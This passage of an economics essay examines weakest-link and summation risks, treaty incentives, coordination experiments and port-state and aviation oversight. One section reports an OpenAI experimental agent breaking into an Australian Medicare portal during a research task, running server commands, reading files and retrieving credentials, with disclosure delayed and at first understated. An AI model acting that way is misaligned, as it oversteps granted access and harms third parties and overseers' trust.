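Nineteen careful countries might each run a risk of 0.01 per cent a year, and one careless country a risk of 1 per cent. The combined risk is then about 1.2 per cent, of which the careless country contributes 84 per cent. If it adopted the others' standards, the world's risk would fall to 0.2 per cent, so the example so far resembles Anarchia.

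If all twenty countries instead run a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, each is ten times safer than the careless country was, but the combined risk rises to about 2 per cent a year. The world's safety therefore depends on more than its least careful jurisdiction. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent with these twenty countries, compared with about 45 per cent when only one was careless.

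Safety from accidents is therefore a summation good, unlike flood protection on Anarchia, where raising any dike except the lowest achieves nothing. A country that lowers its own risk by a hundredth of a percentage point lowers the world's risk by about the same amount, however careful it already was.

When risks are very unequal, the largest one makes up most of the total, which is why the first example looked like a weakest-link problem. The careless country is then the obvious place to start, and probably the easiest, since it has likely neglected some simple precautions. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula for goods between the summation and weakest-link types. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 produce a summation good, and weights of 1, 0 and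 0 a weakest-link good. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 would yield 6.75.

The least careful country also does not always add the most to the total risk. A country with 500 laboratories, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disastrous accident a year, has an annual risk of about 0.5 per cent. A country with a single laboratory that is 100 times as likely to have such an accident has an annual risk of 0.1 per cent. Inspectors who visited only the careless laboratory would miss most of the risk.

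Treating a danger as a weakest-link problem when it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts can also make governments' incentives look better than they are. In Varian's model, identical parties who share a weakest-link good choose the level of care that is best for the group, whatever its size. When efforts add up, a larger group should take more care in total because more people benefit, but the total its members choose stays the same. People who describe every shared hazard as a weakest-link problem may therefore focus too much on one reckless country and overlook the combined risk from nineteen respectable ones.

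### Which dangers have a weakest link?

The formula for combined risk does turn into Anarchia's rule when one jurisdiction is certain to cause the disaster. If jurisdiction *j* slightly reduces its own risk, the world's risk falls by that reduction multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes the disaster. *j*'s care therefore keeps 99 per cent of its value if the others have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, and none if one of them is certain to cause it. An accident in any one year is rarely close to certain, but a government's decision to permit something can be, so weakest-link reasoning suits deliberate choices better than accidents.

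Disease eradication fits the weakest-link model well, because one country where the virus still circulates is already enough to prevent eradication. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and until then no country could be sure that travellers wouldn't bring the disease back. Wild polio persisted in Afghanistan and Pakistan long after nearly every other country had eliminated it. A country that cuts its polio cases by 99 per cent can still export the disease. Anomaly notes that a failed state can be the weak link, which gives other countries a selfish reason to want it stable. Even so, a country that vaccinates nearly all its children protects them well against imported polio, so the weakest link has much less influence over whose children catch the disease than over when the world can stop vaccinating.

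The risk of a virus escaping from a laboratory adds up across every country that handles dangerous viruses, including those with good reputations for safety. The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, who caught the disease in 1978 while working in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. Few people would have considered Britain the least careful country in the world. In 2003 and 2004, the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Laboratory containment would be close to a weakest-link problem only if one country licensed far more dangerous work than any other.

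The risks of **reactor accidents** also add up, but distant reactors add less. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 contaminated large parts of Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia. In Wales it led mainly to restrictions on selling sheep, the last of which ended in 2012, and Australia was barely affected. Austria, which has never operated a nuclear power station, has more reason to worry about Czech reactors than Argentinian ones. The industry's reputation is closer to a weakest-link good, because an accident on one continent can frighten voters on another. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany decided to close its own reactors.

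**Solar geoengineering**, such as spraying sulphate particles to cool the Earth, is harder to classify. Particles from several countries would add up, but one country could supply all of them. Suppose three countries want 0, 0.2 and 1 degree of cooling respectively. The first two could not easily warm the planet again, so all three would get 1 degree. Cooling is roughly a best-shot good if it is beneficial, but if it is a mistake, restraint is a weakest-link good, because the least restrained country determines the outcome. This holds only while nobody can stop that country. Large-scale spraying would take years and be easy to see, so the others would have time to threaten sanctions or worse.

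Releasing AI model weights is also a weakest-link problem. Weights are the numbers that a developer obtains by training a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a company publishes them, people around the world can keep copies that no government can recall. If six companies have equally capable models and one publishes its weights, the other five no longer keep that capability from anyone by withholding theirs. A country with lax laws is a weak link only if a company able to build such a model is based there or moves there. The risk of theft, like the risk of accidents, grows with the number of companies, because each one that stores valuable weights could have them stolen.

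### One good defence can serve everyone

Having many jurisdictions experiment is safer when they are looking for a defence. If twenty countries each have a 10 per cent chance of developing a vaccine that works, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. The others can then use the same design, which makes the vaccine a best-shot good. This also restores part of the case for jurisdictional competition, because countries that try different methods are less likely to fail together. During the Covid pandemic, developers in the United States, Germany, Britain, China, Russia and India produced several kinds of vaccine within about a year, whereas a single world programme might have backed the wrong kind.

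Hirshleifer's result suggests that countries will put too little effort into such defences, while Barrett counted single best efforts among the things one country has reason to supply alone. Both can be right. A country that expects to lose $50 billion in a pandemic will pay $10 billion for a vaccine even if nobody else contributes. It won't pay another $10 billion to have the vaccine a month sooner if it would gain only $5 billion from that month, although the world might gain $100 billion.

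A good design is also not enough by itself. The supply of doses depends on the total output of many factories, and a dose protects mainly the person who receives it. Similarly, one competent programmer can write a software patch for the whole world, but it doesn't protect a server until the owner installs it, and it may show attackers where to look. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have urged organisations to install patches faster. They warned that AI is shortening the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks on it, Cyber Daily reported. Writing a patch is thus a best-shot good, but installing it is an inner dike that each organisation has to build for itself.

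### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to the American company OpenAI, which did not tell the Australian government about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach crossed a border, but the harm stayed in one country, so this was not a shared hazard. Still, the record is detailed enough for us to examine whose care made the difference.

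OpenAI had given the agent a harmless task. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), it had asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. It had no plans to release the model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

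Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by a different agency, Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings and saved a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

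OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but by the end of the month its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

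A break-in required both an agent that would attempt it and an open server. If *a* is the chance that OpenAI allows an attempt and *d* is the chance that the server is open, the chance of a break-in is *a* × *d*, which is zero if either is zero. Safety between OpenAI and Services Australia therefore resembled a best-shot good, because one sufficiently careful party would have been enough to prevent a break-in.

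There is unusually direct evidence that the defender's care mattered, because the same agent tried to get into two agencies and succeeded with only one. The institute's access controls kept it out and those of Services Australia did not, though OpenAI's safeguards were no better on the first attempt than on the second. In a separate incident, somebody had left an access key to a Victorian health agency's reporting system exposed, and OpenAI's agents found it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

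The Australian government had some warning. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, an official advisory to government bodies, cautioned that advanced AI increases the danger from known flaws, old systems and poor security habits. A few years earlier, the national audit office had found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency accepted all ten of the audit office's recommendations. Because that audit covered incident response, it is more relevant to the unread email than to the open server. After the breach, The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reported that the government would retire vulnerable systems faster.

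The institute's good controls protected only the institute, whereas tighter limits by OpenAI on its agents' internet access could have protected every site they might have visited. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. Varian discusses a principle from accident law that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. He adds that the principle is correct only in special cases, but it is a reasonable guide here. OpenAI could surely have restrained its own experimental models for less than it would cost the rest of the world to secure every server they could reach. The company has since added network restrictions and more monitoring. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. That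 advice serves OpenAI's interests, but it is also sensible because criminals use agents too.

The number of runs matters here in the same way as the number of laboratories, because even a very low failure rate can cause a lot of trouble when there are enough runs. If the review covered two billion runs and OpenAI has found most of the victims, about one organisation was affected for every 20 million runs.

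It is hard to identify a least careful jurisdiction in this case. The agent came from a leading company in a country with many AI developers, not from a haven with no rules. The server belonged to a rich government whose deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, still maintains that its cybersecurity agencies are among the best in the world. Australia now plans a regulator and binding standards for every company with frontier models that wants to operate there, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). It is unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law.

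Neither side noticed the break-in when it happened, and Kwon agreed that it might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. That was largely because the agent was looking for figures on skin medicines and had got into a statistics portal, but somebody with worse intentions could have used the same opening.

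## Does a weakest-link danger call for a global minimum rule?

When a danger has a weakest link, raising the lowest standard makes everyone safer, which raising any other standard can't do. This seems to be a strong argument for a minimum rule, a standard that jurisdictions may exceed but not go below. If a few countries let people publish recipes for dangerous viruses, a minimum rule would require those countries to forbid it, and countries that already do wouldn't have to change their laws.

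A weakest-link danger does not by itself justify a global minimum rule. Governments that share such a danger can't rely on one another's efforts, so they already have a reason to be careful and may not need a rule. If a country stays careless, that is probably because the burden of more care would outweigh the benefit to it, and then it has no reason to sign one. Weakest-link reasoning also applies to fewer dangers than it seems to, since the risk from laboratory accidents mostly adds up across countries instead of depending on the least careful one.

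### Why the laggard refuses

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, study when countries would join an agreement on such a danger and stay in it. In their model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Everyone's safety depends on the lowest effort by any country, member or not. An agreement lasts if no member would do better by leaving.

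Identical countries don't need an agreement. They all want the same level of safety, and a country that did less would lose safety it values more than the money it saved.

Identical countries can manage without an agreement when the danger depends on the weakest link, but they badly need one when their efforts add up. Suppose four identical countries each gain 1 from every unit of care that any of them takes, and a country that takes *q* units loses *q*²/2 by doing so. Acting alone, each takes 1 unit and ends up with 3.5. Under an agreement, each would take 4 units and end up with 8. But if one country left and the other three continued with 3 units each, the one that left would get 9.5, so they can't keep all four in the agreement. An agreement among three of them could last, though its members would get only 5.5 each.

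Countries that differ do need an agreement on a weakest-link danger. As an illustration, take three countries called A, B and C. Safety *Q* is the lowest of their three efforts. Country *i* gains *bᵢ* for each unit of safety, and its effort *qᵢ* costs it *qᵢ*²/2, so it ends up with

*bᵢQ − qᵢ²/2*.

A values safety least, with a *b* of 1, compared with 3 for B and 5 for C. Each country would like *Q* to equal its own *b*, because beyond that point the burden of extra effort exceeds the value of the extra safety. A stops at 1, and so do B and C, since any further effort would be wasted. Their net benefits are 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, or 7.5 in total.

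The best common effort is 3, which would raise the total to 13.5. B would get 4.5 and C would get 10.5, but A would fall from 0.5 to −1.5. A would refuse this minimum, and any other above 1, because 1 is already the level it likes best. Caparrós and Finus prove that, in general, no agreement that raises safety will last without transfers, meaning payments or help in kind in return for higher standards.

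A needs a transfer of at least 2 to be no worse off than before. Whether the others will pay depends on what they could get by leaving:

- If A left, safety would fall back to 1 and A would get 0.5.
- If B left, A and C would settle on an effort of 3 between them. That is what B wants anyway, so B would get 4.5.
- If C left, A and B would settle on 2, and C would get 8.

These amounts add up to 13, less than the 13.5 the three can produce together, so transfers can keep all of them in. C can afford to pay A up to 2.5. B pays nothing because its departure would have no effect.

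### One laggard and several possible donors

The margin in this example is small and depends on how the countries differ. The table compares four groups of three countries. In every group, the values of *b* average 3, so the best common effort is 3 and the best total is 13.5.

| Values of *b* | Effort without an agreement | Total without an agreement | Sum of what each could get by leaving | Can transfers keep all three in? |
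|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 13.5 | 13.5 | No transfers needed |
| 2, 2, 5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 7.5 | 13 | Yes, narrowly |
| 1, 4, 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 14.25 | No |

In the bottom row, one laggard faces two countries that care a lot about safety, and each would rather the other paid. When only one country cares that much, it knows nobody else will pay. Caparrós and Finus find the same pattern in general. Agreements hold best when most countries are a little below average and one is far above it, and worst when one country lags far behind the rest.

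Unfortunately, the agreements that are easiest to sustain often achieve the least. The group with values of 2, 2 and 5 can easily keep its agreement but gains only 1.5 from it, whereas the group with values of 1, 4 and 4 would gain 6. Caparrós and Finus (2020) conclude in the published version of their paper that the differences which make agreements stable tend to occur with low gains from cooperation.

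But a treaty doesn't have to include everyone to be useful. In the bottom row, one of the keen countries could make a deal with the laggard alone. The two would choose an effort of 2.5, and the other keen country would match it because it wants even more safety. The total would be 13.125, so the deal would achieve 94 per cent of the possible gain with one of the three countries outside it. The outsider avoids paying the laggard but has no reason to be less careful. For a pure weakest-link danger, then, a bargain with the laggard may matter much more than a global treaty.

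### Why people who want the same thing still fail

In the examples so far, the countries have always reached the best outcome that no country would abandon alone, but they might not. If A, B and C each expect the others to make no effort, none of them gains by making any, and they can stay at zero indefinitely. Identical countries could get stuck in the same way. Economists have run many experiments to see which outcome people reach.

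The best-known weakest-link experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 every round without talking to one another. A student earned 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

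The students all wanted the same outcome, and none could gain by abandoning it once they had reached it. Yet within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing 1, the lowest effort, according to Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991). When the experimenters made effort free, 96 per cent were choosing 7, the highest, by the fifth round. When they brought the cost back, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within another five rounds, so choosing 7 while effort was free had not created a lasting habit.

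The students were acting sensibly. If a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worth the risk only if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that all of them will choose 7. With one partner who is 95 per cent reliable, 7 is clearly the better choice. With fifteen such partners, the chance that all of them choose 7 is only 46 per cent, so 1 is safer. A country that depended on 194 others in this way would need each of them to be more than 99.6 per cent reliable. The threshold is 50 per cent because safety in the experiment was worth only twice its cost. If it were worth ten times its cost, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, but each of the 194 would still have to be about 98.8 per cent reliable.

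Small groups do much better. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several earlier experiments. By the fifth round, everyone was choosing 7 in 86 per cent of pairs but in only 18 per cent of groups of three. Effort had fallen to 1 in 80 per cent of groups of six and in every group of eight or more.

Weber then tried building large groups slowly. Pairs of students played until they were used to choosing high numbers, and newcomers joined, usually one at a time, until there were twelve players. In three of the nine groups where newcomers had seen the earlier results, everyone was still choosing 7 when the group reached twelve. Two more groups kept some of their earlier success. The other four ended at the lowest number, as did all three groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results and all five groups that started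 with twelve players.

A treaty could grow this way, starting with a few careful countries and admitting others once they had seen it work. But a country waiting to join a treaty on dangerous viruses can cause a pandemic in the meantime, whereas the students waiting to join Weber's groups couldn't hurt the people already playing.

Seeing what others do before deciding also helps. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested Hirshleifer's prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods. The results strongly supported it when players moved one after another, but players who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal.

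But a leader's good example is not always enough. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, used a harder game in which effort cost more relative to its benefits. One player led the group by either suggesting an effort level or choosing their own first, in view of the others. Groups that had already fallen to the lowest effort did not recover for long, and only 30 to 40 per cent of new groups avoided falling to it. A sizable minority of followers chose the lowest effort whatever the leader did, and one such person was enough to ruin the result for a whole group. A country that adopts strict laws in the hope that others will follow takes the same risk.

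### When nobody knows how much care is enough

In these games each extra unit of common effort brought a little more benefit. With many dangers, care may instead prevent disaster only once it reaches a certain level, and nobody knows exactly what that level is. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Everyone in a group lost €15 unless each member contributed at least a certain number of tokens. Before choosing, members told the group how much they intended to give and suggested a total for everyone, but neither was binding.

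Nine out of ten groups succeeded when the students knew that the required number was 15, but the average chance of success fell to 15 per cent when they knew only that it was between 10 and 20. Average contributions hardly changed. Groups failed mainly because a few people gave too little, including the 5 per cent who gave nothing, and nobody else could make up for them. In similar groups where only the total mattered, the success rate was 60 per cent with a known target and 50 per cent with an unknown one, although earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg had found that uncertainty greatly reduced success there too.

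Promises did help, even though nobody had to keep them. Without them, only 30 per cent of groups reached the known target of 15, and with an unknown target the chance of success was about 2 per cent. This suggests a benefit of a minimum rule that is missing from the simple argument: even if every country wants to be careful, each can learn from a clear rule what the others intend to do. But a rule can't remove the uncertainty about how much care is enough. If governments agree on 12 when 15 is needed, the disaster can still happen even if they all comply.

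Students playing for a few euros are a poor model of governments, which can negotiate for years, send inspectors and punish one another. Results also vary between groups of participants. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) notes that Danish participants in another experiment did unusually well in groups of up to six. I would not use any of these percentages to predict how many countries will keep a treaty. The effect of group size is much more dependable, since it appears in one experiment after another and follows from simple arithmetic.

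### Choosing whom to deal with

Riedl and colleagues found a much more reliable cure. They repeated the game of van Huyck and colleagues with students in Maastricht, in groups of 8 and 24, for 30 rounds. In some groups, everybody had to play with everybody else, and in the groups of 24 that played this way, somebody chose 1 in every round. In other groups, two people played together only if both agreed to, and each person's result depended on the lowest effort among their own partners. More partners meant higher earnings, so cutting somebody off often cost money.

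With this freedom, at least 98 per cent of the players in the groups of 24 chose 7 in each round from the ninth to the last. Nine of the ten groups of eight had every player choosing 7 within ten rounds. Players in these smaller groups raised one another's effort through exclusion. They cut off a partner who made the lowest effort in their circle 38.5 per cent of the time, and about 72 per cent of those cut off then tried harder. Most of the excluded players soon rejoined.

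This remedy is weaker against a global danger. Cutting off a careless partner protected the careful players at once, because the partner's low effort no longer counted against them. A country can stop trading with a careless neighbour, but it will still catch the neighbour's engineered virus if the virus spreads widely enough. Ending trade can only make the neighbour poorer, which may not persuade it to take more care.

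The experiments don't show whether that would be enough. If anything, they suggest the protection mattered a good deal. *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version of the study, reports that choosing partners also raised efforts when exclusion did not materially affect the person left out. Countries facing a shared hazard are in the opposite position, since excluding a country may hurt it but does not protect the others.

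### Countries that can't pay and countries that won't

Two countries may be equally careless for different reasons. Suppose one values safety at 3 per unit, like B, but has few trained inspectors, so care costs it three times as much as it costs B. It will choose an effort of 1, as A did. If other countries train its inspectors and supply equipment until its costs match B's, it will choose 3 without further persuasion.

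Now suppose another country also values safety at 3 per unit, but earns money by attracting companies that want to avoid rules. Each unit of care drives away business worth 4. This country will choose no care, even if inspectors and equipment are free. To change its choice, other countries have to pay it more than 1 for each unit of care, or threaten it with a penalty of more than 1 for each unit it fails to provide.

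A country may have purely selfish reasons to help another that can't afford precautions. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote the economist Simon Vicary's remark that such gifts can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". They tested this with pairs of students in New Zealand. In one version, the rich player had 8.25 units of money and the poor player had 1.75. Without help, the poor player could contribute at most 1 unit to the common good, which gave the rich player a score of 19 and the poor player 9. If the rich player gave the poor player 3 units, both could contribute 3, which raised their scores to 27 and 25.

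Vicary and Todd Sandler argued in 2002 that cash could leave both sides better off than help in kind, provided that they were equally efficient at producing the common good. Lei and colleagues ran an experiment with payoffs for which theory predicted no difference. When the wealth gap was wide, help in kind worked better, producing an average level of 2.77 against 2.46 for cash, where the ideal was 3. Poor players spent less on themselves when the help went straight into the common good. When the gap was narrow, cash did better, by 2.42 to 2.20, mainly because players wasted less on efforts that their partners didn't match. The wealth gap between the countries that most fear an engineered pandemic and those least able to prevent one is usually wide, so laboratory equipment and training would probably help more than money.

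Donors can't always tell whether a country is too poor to enforce strict rules or profits from lax ones, because a government that profits has an incentive to claim poverty. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2011) analyses a weakest-link good when participants know only their own costs of contributing. Even the best equilibrium is then inefficient, though letting participants communicate first can improve the result. Offering inspectors instead of money may be a useful test. A country that lacks inspectors should welcome them, while one that profits from avoiding inspection will probably find reasons to refuse. Some governments will refuse foreign inspectors out of national pride or to protect military secrets, so a refusal doesn't prove that a country profits from lax rules.

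Paying countries that profit from carelessness also gives them a reason to threaten to be more careless. A needed only 2 to accept an effort of 3. But if A could convince B and C that it would otherwise make no effort, they would pay up to 15 between them, because they would get nothing without A's effort. A would lose only the 0.5 it gets from its usual effort if it carried out the threat. Other countries that had been reasonably careful might also become careless to qualify for payment.

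Something like this seems to have happened with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Under a United Nations scheme, factories in China, India and elsewhere earned carbon credits for destroying the gas. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more of it to be paid for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting those credits in 2013.

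Donors can reduce this temptation by basing payments on what a country was doing before anyone offered money, and by paying only for improvements they can check. They can also penalize a country that invents a new danger, so that it ends up worse off. But countries that impose penalties usually lose some trade themselves, so each would prefer to leave the job to another.

### Why a floor is enough

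Harmonisation means giving all jurisdictions the same rules, so none can be stricter or laxer than the others. The weakest-link argument doesn't require this, because if the danger depends only on the lowest effort any country makes, a country that goes beyond the minimum wastes its own money but doesn't make anyone else less safe.

Most real dangers also give other countries a reason to welcome stricter rules. Where the risks of accidents add up, extra care by a country that already meets the minimum still makes everyone safer, and harmonisation would forbid it. Carlsson and colleagues allowed for this in their experiment, where every token gave the whole group a small benefit whether or not the group reached its target. They compare this effect to vaccination, which limits the spread of existing variants of a virus and also makes new ones less likely to emerge.

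A floor also lets countries be stricter than the minimum, which helps if governments have set it too low. The stricter countries will cause fewer accidents, and their experience may show that more care is practical. A floor is probably easier to negotiate too, since a strict country can sign without weakening its own laws. For the same reason, though, strict countries may accept a floor so low that it changes nothing.

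The best argument for going further than a minimum rule is that strict rules can also harm other countries. A country that bans a dangerous project may send it to a laxer country, and a country that bans all research on a virus may prevent a vaccine that would have helped everyone. A decent minimum limits the damage in the first case, because the project can't move anywhere with weaker rules than that. In the second, other countries can still do the research if they meet the minimum. Some details are worth harmonising for practical reasons, such as how laboratories report accidents, because nobody can add up reports that count different things.

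### What the floor has to cover

The weakest-link argument best supports a minimum rule for decisions that one country can make for everyone, such as publishing the method for making a deadly virus or releasing the weights of a dangerous AI model. A single exception can undo such a rule. If a treaty binds universities but not companies, a company can still make the method public.

The rule also has to apply to governments' own work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the deaths were local, but a contagious agent could have escaped in the same way. States are least willing to open military laboratories to foreigners, so covering them is likely to be the hardest part of any agreement.

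A standard of care alone can't limit the risk of accidents, because that risk also depends on the number of laboratories. If the number doubles and every laboratory just meets the standard, the world's risk roughly doubles without anyone breaking the rule. Governments would need to limit the total amount of dangerous work or tighten the standard as the work expands.

Countries must also be able to check on one another, but checking alone is not enough. Van Huyck and colleagues usually told their students only the lowest effort in the group. Announcing everybody's effort instead seems to have made little difference. The students could see that somebody was choosing a low number, but they had no way to help, pay or punish that person.

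The rule doesn't have to bind all 195 countries at first, because most of them can't yet build the most capable AI systems or engineer a new virus. Members of a smaller group should find it easier to trust one another, although Weber's figures show that the difficulty grows quickly even from two players to three. More countries will be able to do such work as it gets cheaper, and the best time to bring them in is before then, while they have no industry to lose.

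## Have minimum rules raised the standards of the laxest countries?

Shipping, aviation and nuclear power have had international minimum rules for decades, and in each industry some countries spend little on safety. The three sets of rules have broadly similar requirements but differ in who checks compliance, what a country loses by falling short, and what has happened to the worst performers.

### Ships that have to come into port

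A ship follows the safety law of the country where its owner registers it, and owners can register a ship almost anywhere, even in landlocked Mongolia. Countries that welcome foreign owners are called flags of convenience, and the largest are Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. They earn fees from every ship but suffer little if one sinks far away. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil on the French coast.

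International treaties set minimum standards for ships, such as rules on fire doors, lifeboats and crew training. The country whose flag a ship flies is supposed to enforce them, but any port the ship visits can enforce them too. Port inspectors can board a foreign ship, list its defects and hold it until the owner makes it safe. Canada and 26 European countries coordinate these inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU). The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found defects in 60 per cent of them, detained ships 688 times (4.18 per cent of inspections) and issued 19 bans from the region's ports.

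A detained ship earns nothing while its owner still pays the crew. The flag country can lose too, because owners may move their ships to a flag that causes them less trouble. The Paris group publishes white, grey and black lists of flags based on three years of inspections. If a white-listed flag has also been through an international audit, its ships can qualify as low risk, and inspectors visit low-risk ships less often. Countries still compete for shipowners, but they can now do so by supervising ships well.

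A flag with *N* inspections makes the white list if it has fewer detentions than about

*0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645√(0.07 × 0.93 × N)*.

The group tolerates a detention rate of 7 per cent, and the last term in the formula makes it unlikely that a flag qualifies by luck. Panama had 338 detentions from 2023 to 2025, below its limit of 369.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
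|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

All three of the largest flags of convenience are on the white list, although Panama is there partly because the list's limit is generous. Landlocked Luxembourg had only one detention in 217 inspections. The worst ships are concentrated under a few small flags. In 2025 the ten black-listed flags accounted for 5 per cent of inspections but 20 per cent of detentions.

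These figures don't show how much the flag countries improved. The owner of a rusty ship may choose Cameroon because a stricter registry would refuse the ship. If so, pressure on the larger flags has partly moved bad ships to other registries. The worst flags also changed in different directions between 2024 and 2025, when Belize's detention rate fell from 19.5 to 9.8 per cent and Cameroon's rose from 26.1 to 34.3 per cent.

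Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The Paris group's detention rate rose from 2.94 per cent in 2020 to 4.18 per cent in 2025. The rate fell in Asia and the Pacific, where inspectors carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so a higher rate may mean that ships got worse, or that inspectors got stricter or better at choosing which ships to inspect.

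The Tokyo group thinks its inspections have made shipping safer. As evidence, *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that casualties have declined and that the casualty rate is strongly correlated with the detention rate. But both rates would also fall if owners replaced old ships with better ones. A more convincing study would follow individual ships from one inspection to the next, or compare ships of the same age and design that visit different ports.

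Port inspectors also can't check a ship that stays out of port. The Paris group warns that substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without stopping at any port. Shipping Telegraph reports that a growing number of ships fly the flags of countries that never registered them.

### Airlines that want to land

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for aviation. It audits governments, not airlines, to see whether each has the laws, inspectors and expertise to supervise its own industry. ICAO reported in July 2026 that the average score had reached 69 per cent. Governments did worst at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuing inspections.

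The agency cannot ground a country's aircraft, but other governments can refuse to let them land. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration reviews whether foreign governments meet the international standards and can keep out the airlines of those that don't. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) describes this as one of several layers of pressure, since one country's decision often leads others to reconsider their own flights.

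Mexico failed the American review in May 2021. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. A country whose airlines don't fly to the United States would have had much less reason to act quickly.

Some countries need help more than pressure. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. According to Trager and colleagues, this resolved the concern. But the European Union, which had barred Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, kept its ban for years afterwards. A country that passes the agency's test, or another country's, can still have its airlines barred elsewhere.

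Africa, the worst-performing region, is still far behind the world average. Its airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 12.13 the year before, according to Observer24's *Africa leads global aviation accident rates in 2025*. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a world rate of 1.32. Both figures come from the airlines' trade association, which counts accidents differently from the UN agency. Africa had only seven accidents, so two more or two fewer would have changed its rate by more than a quarter.

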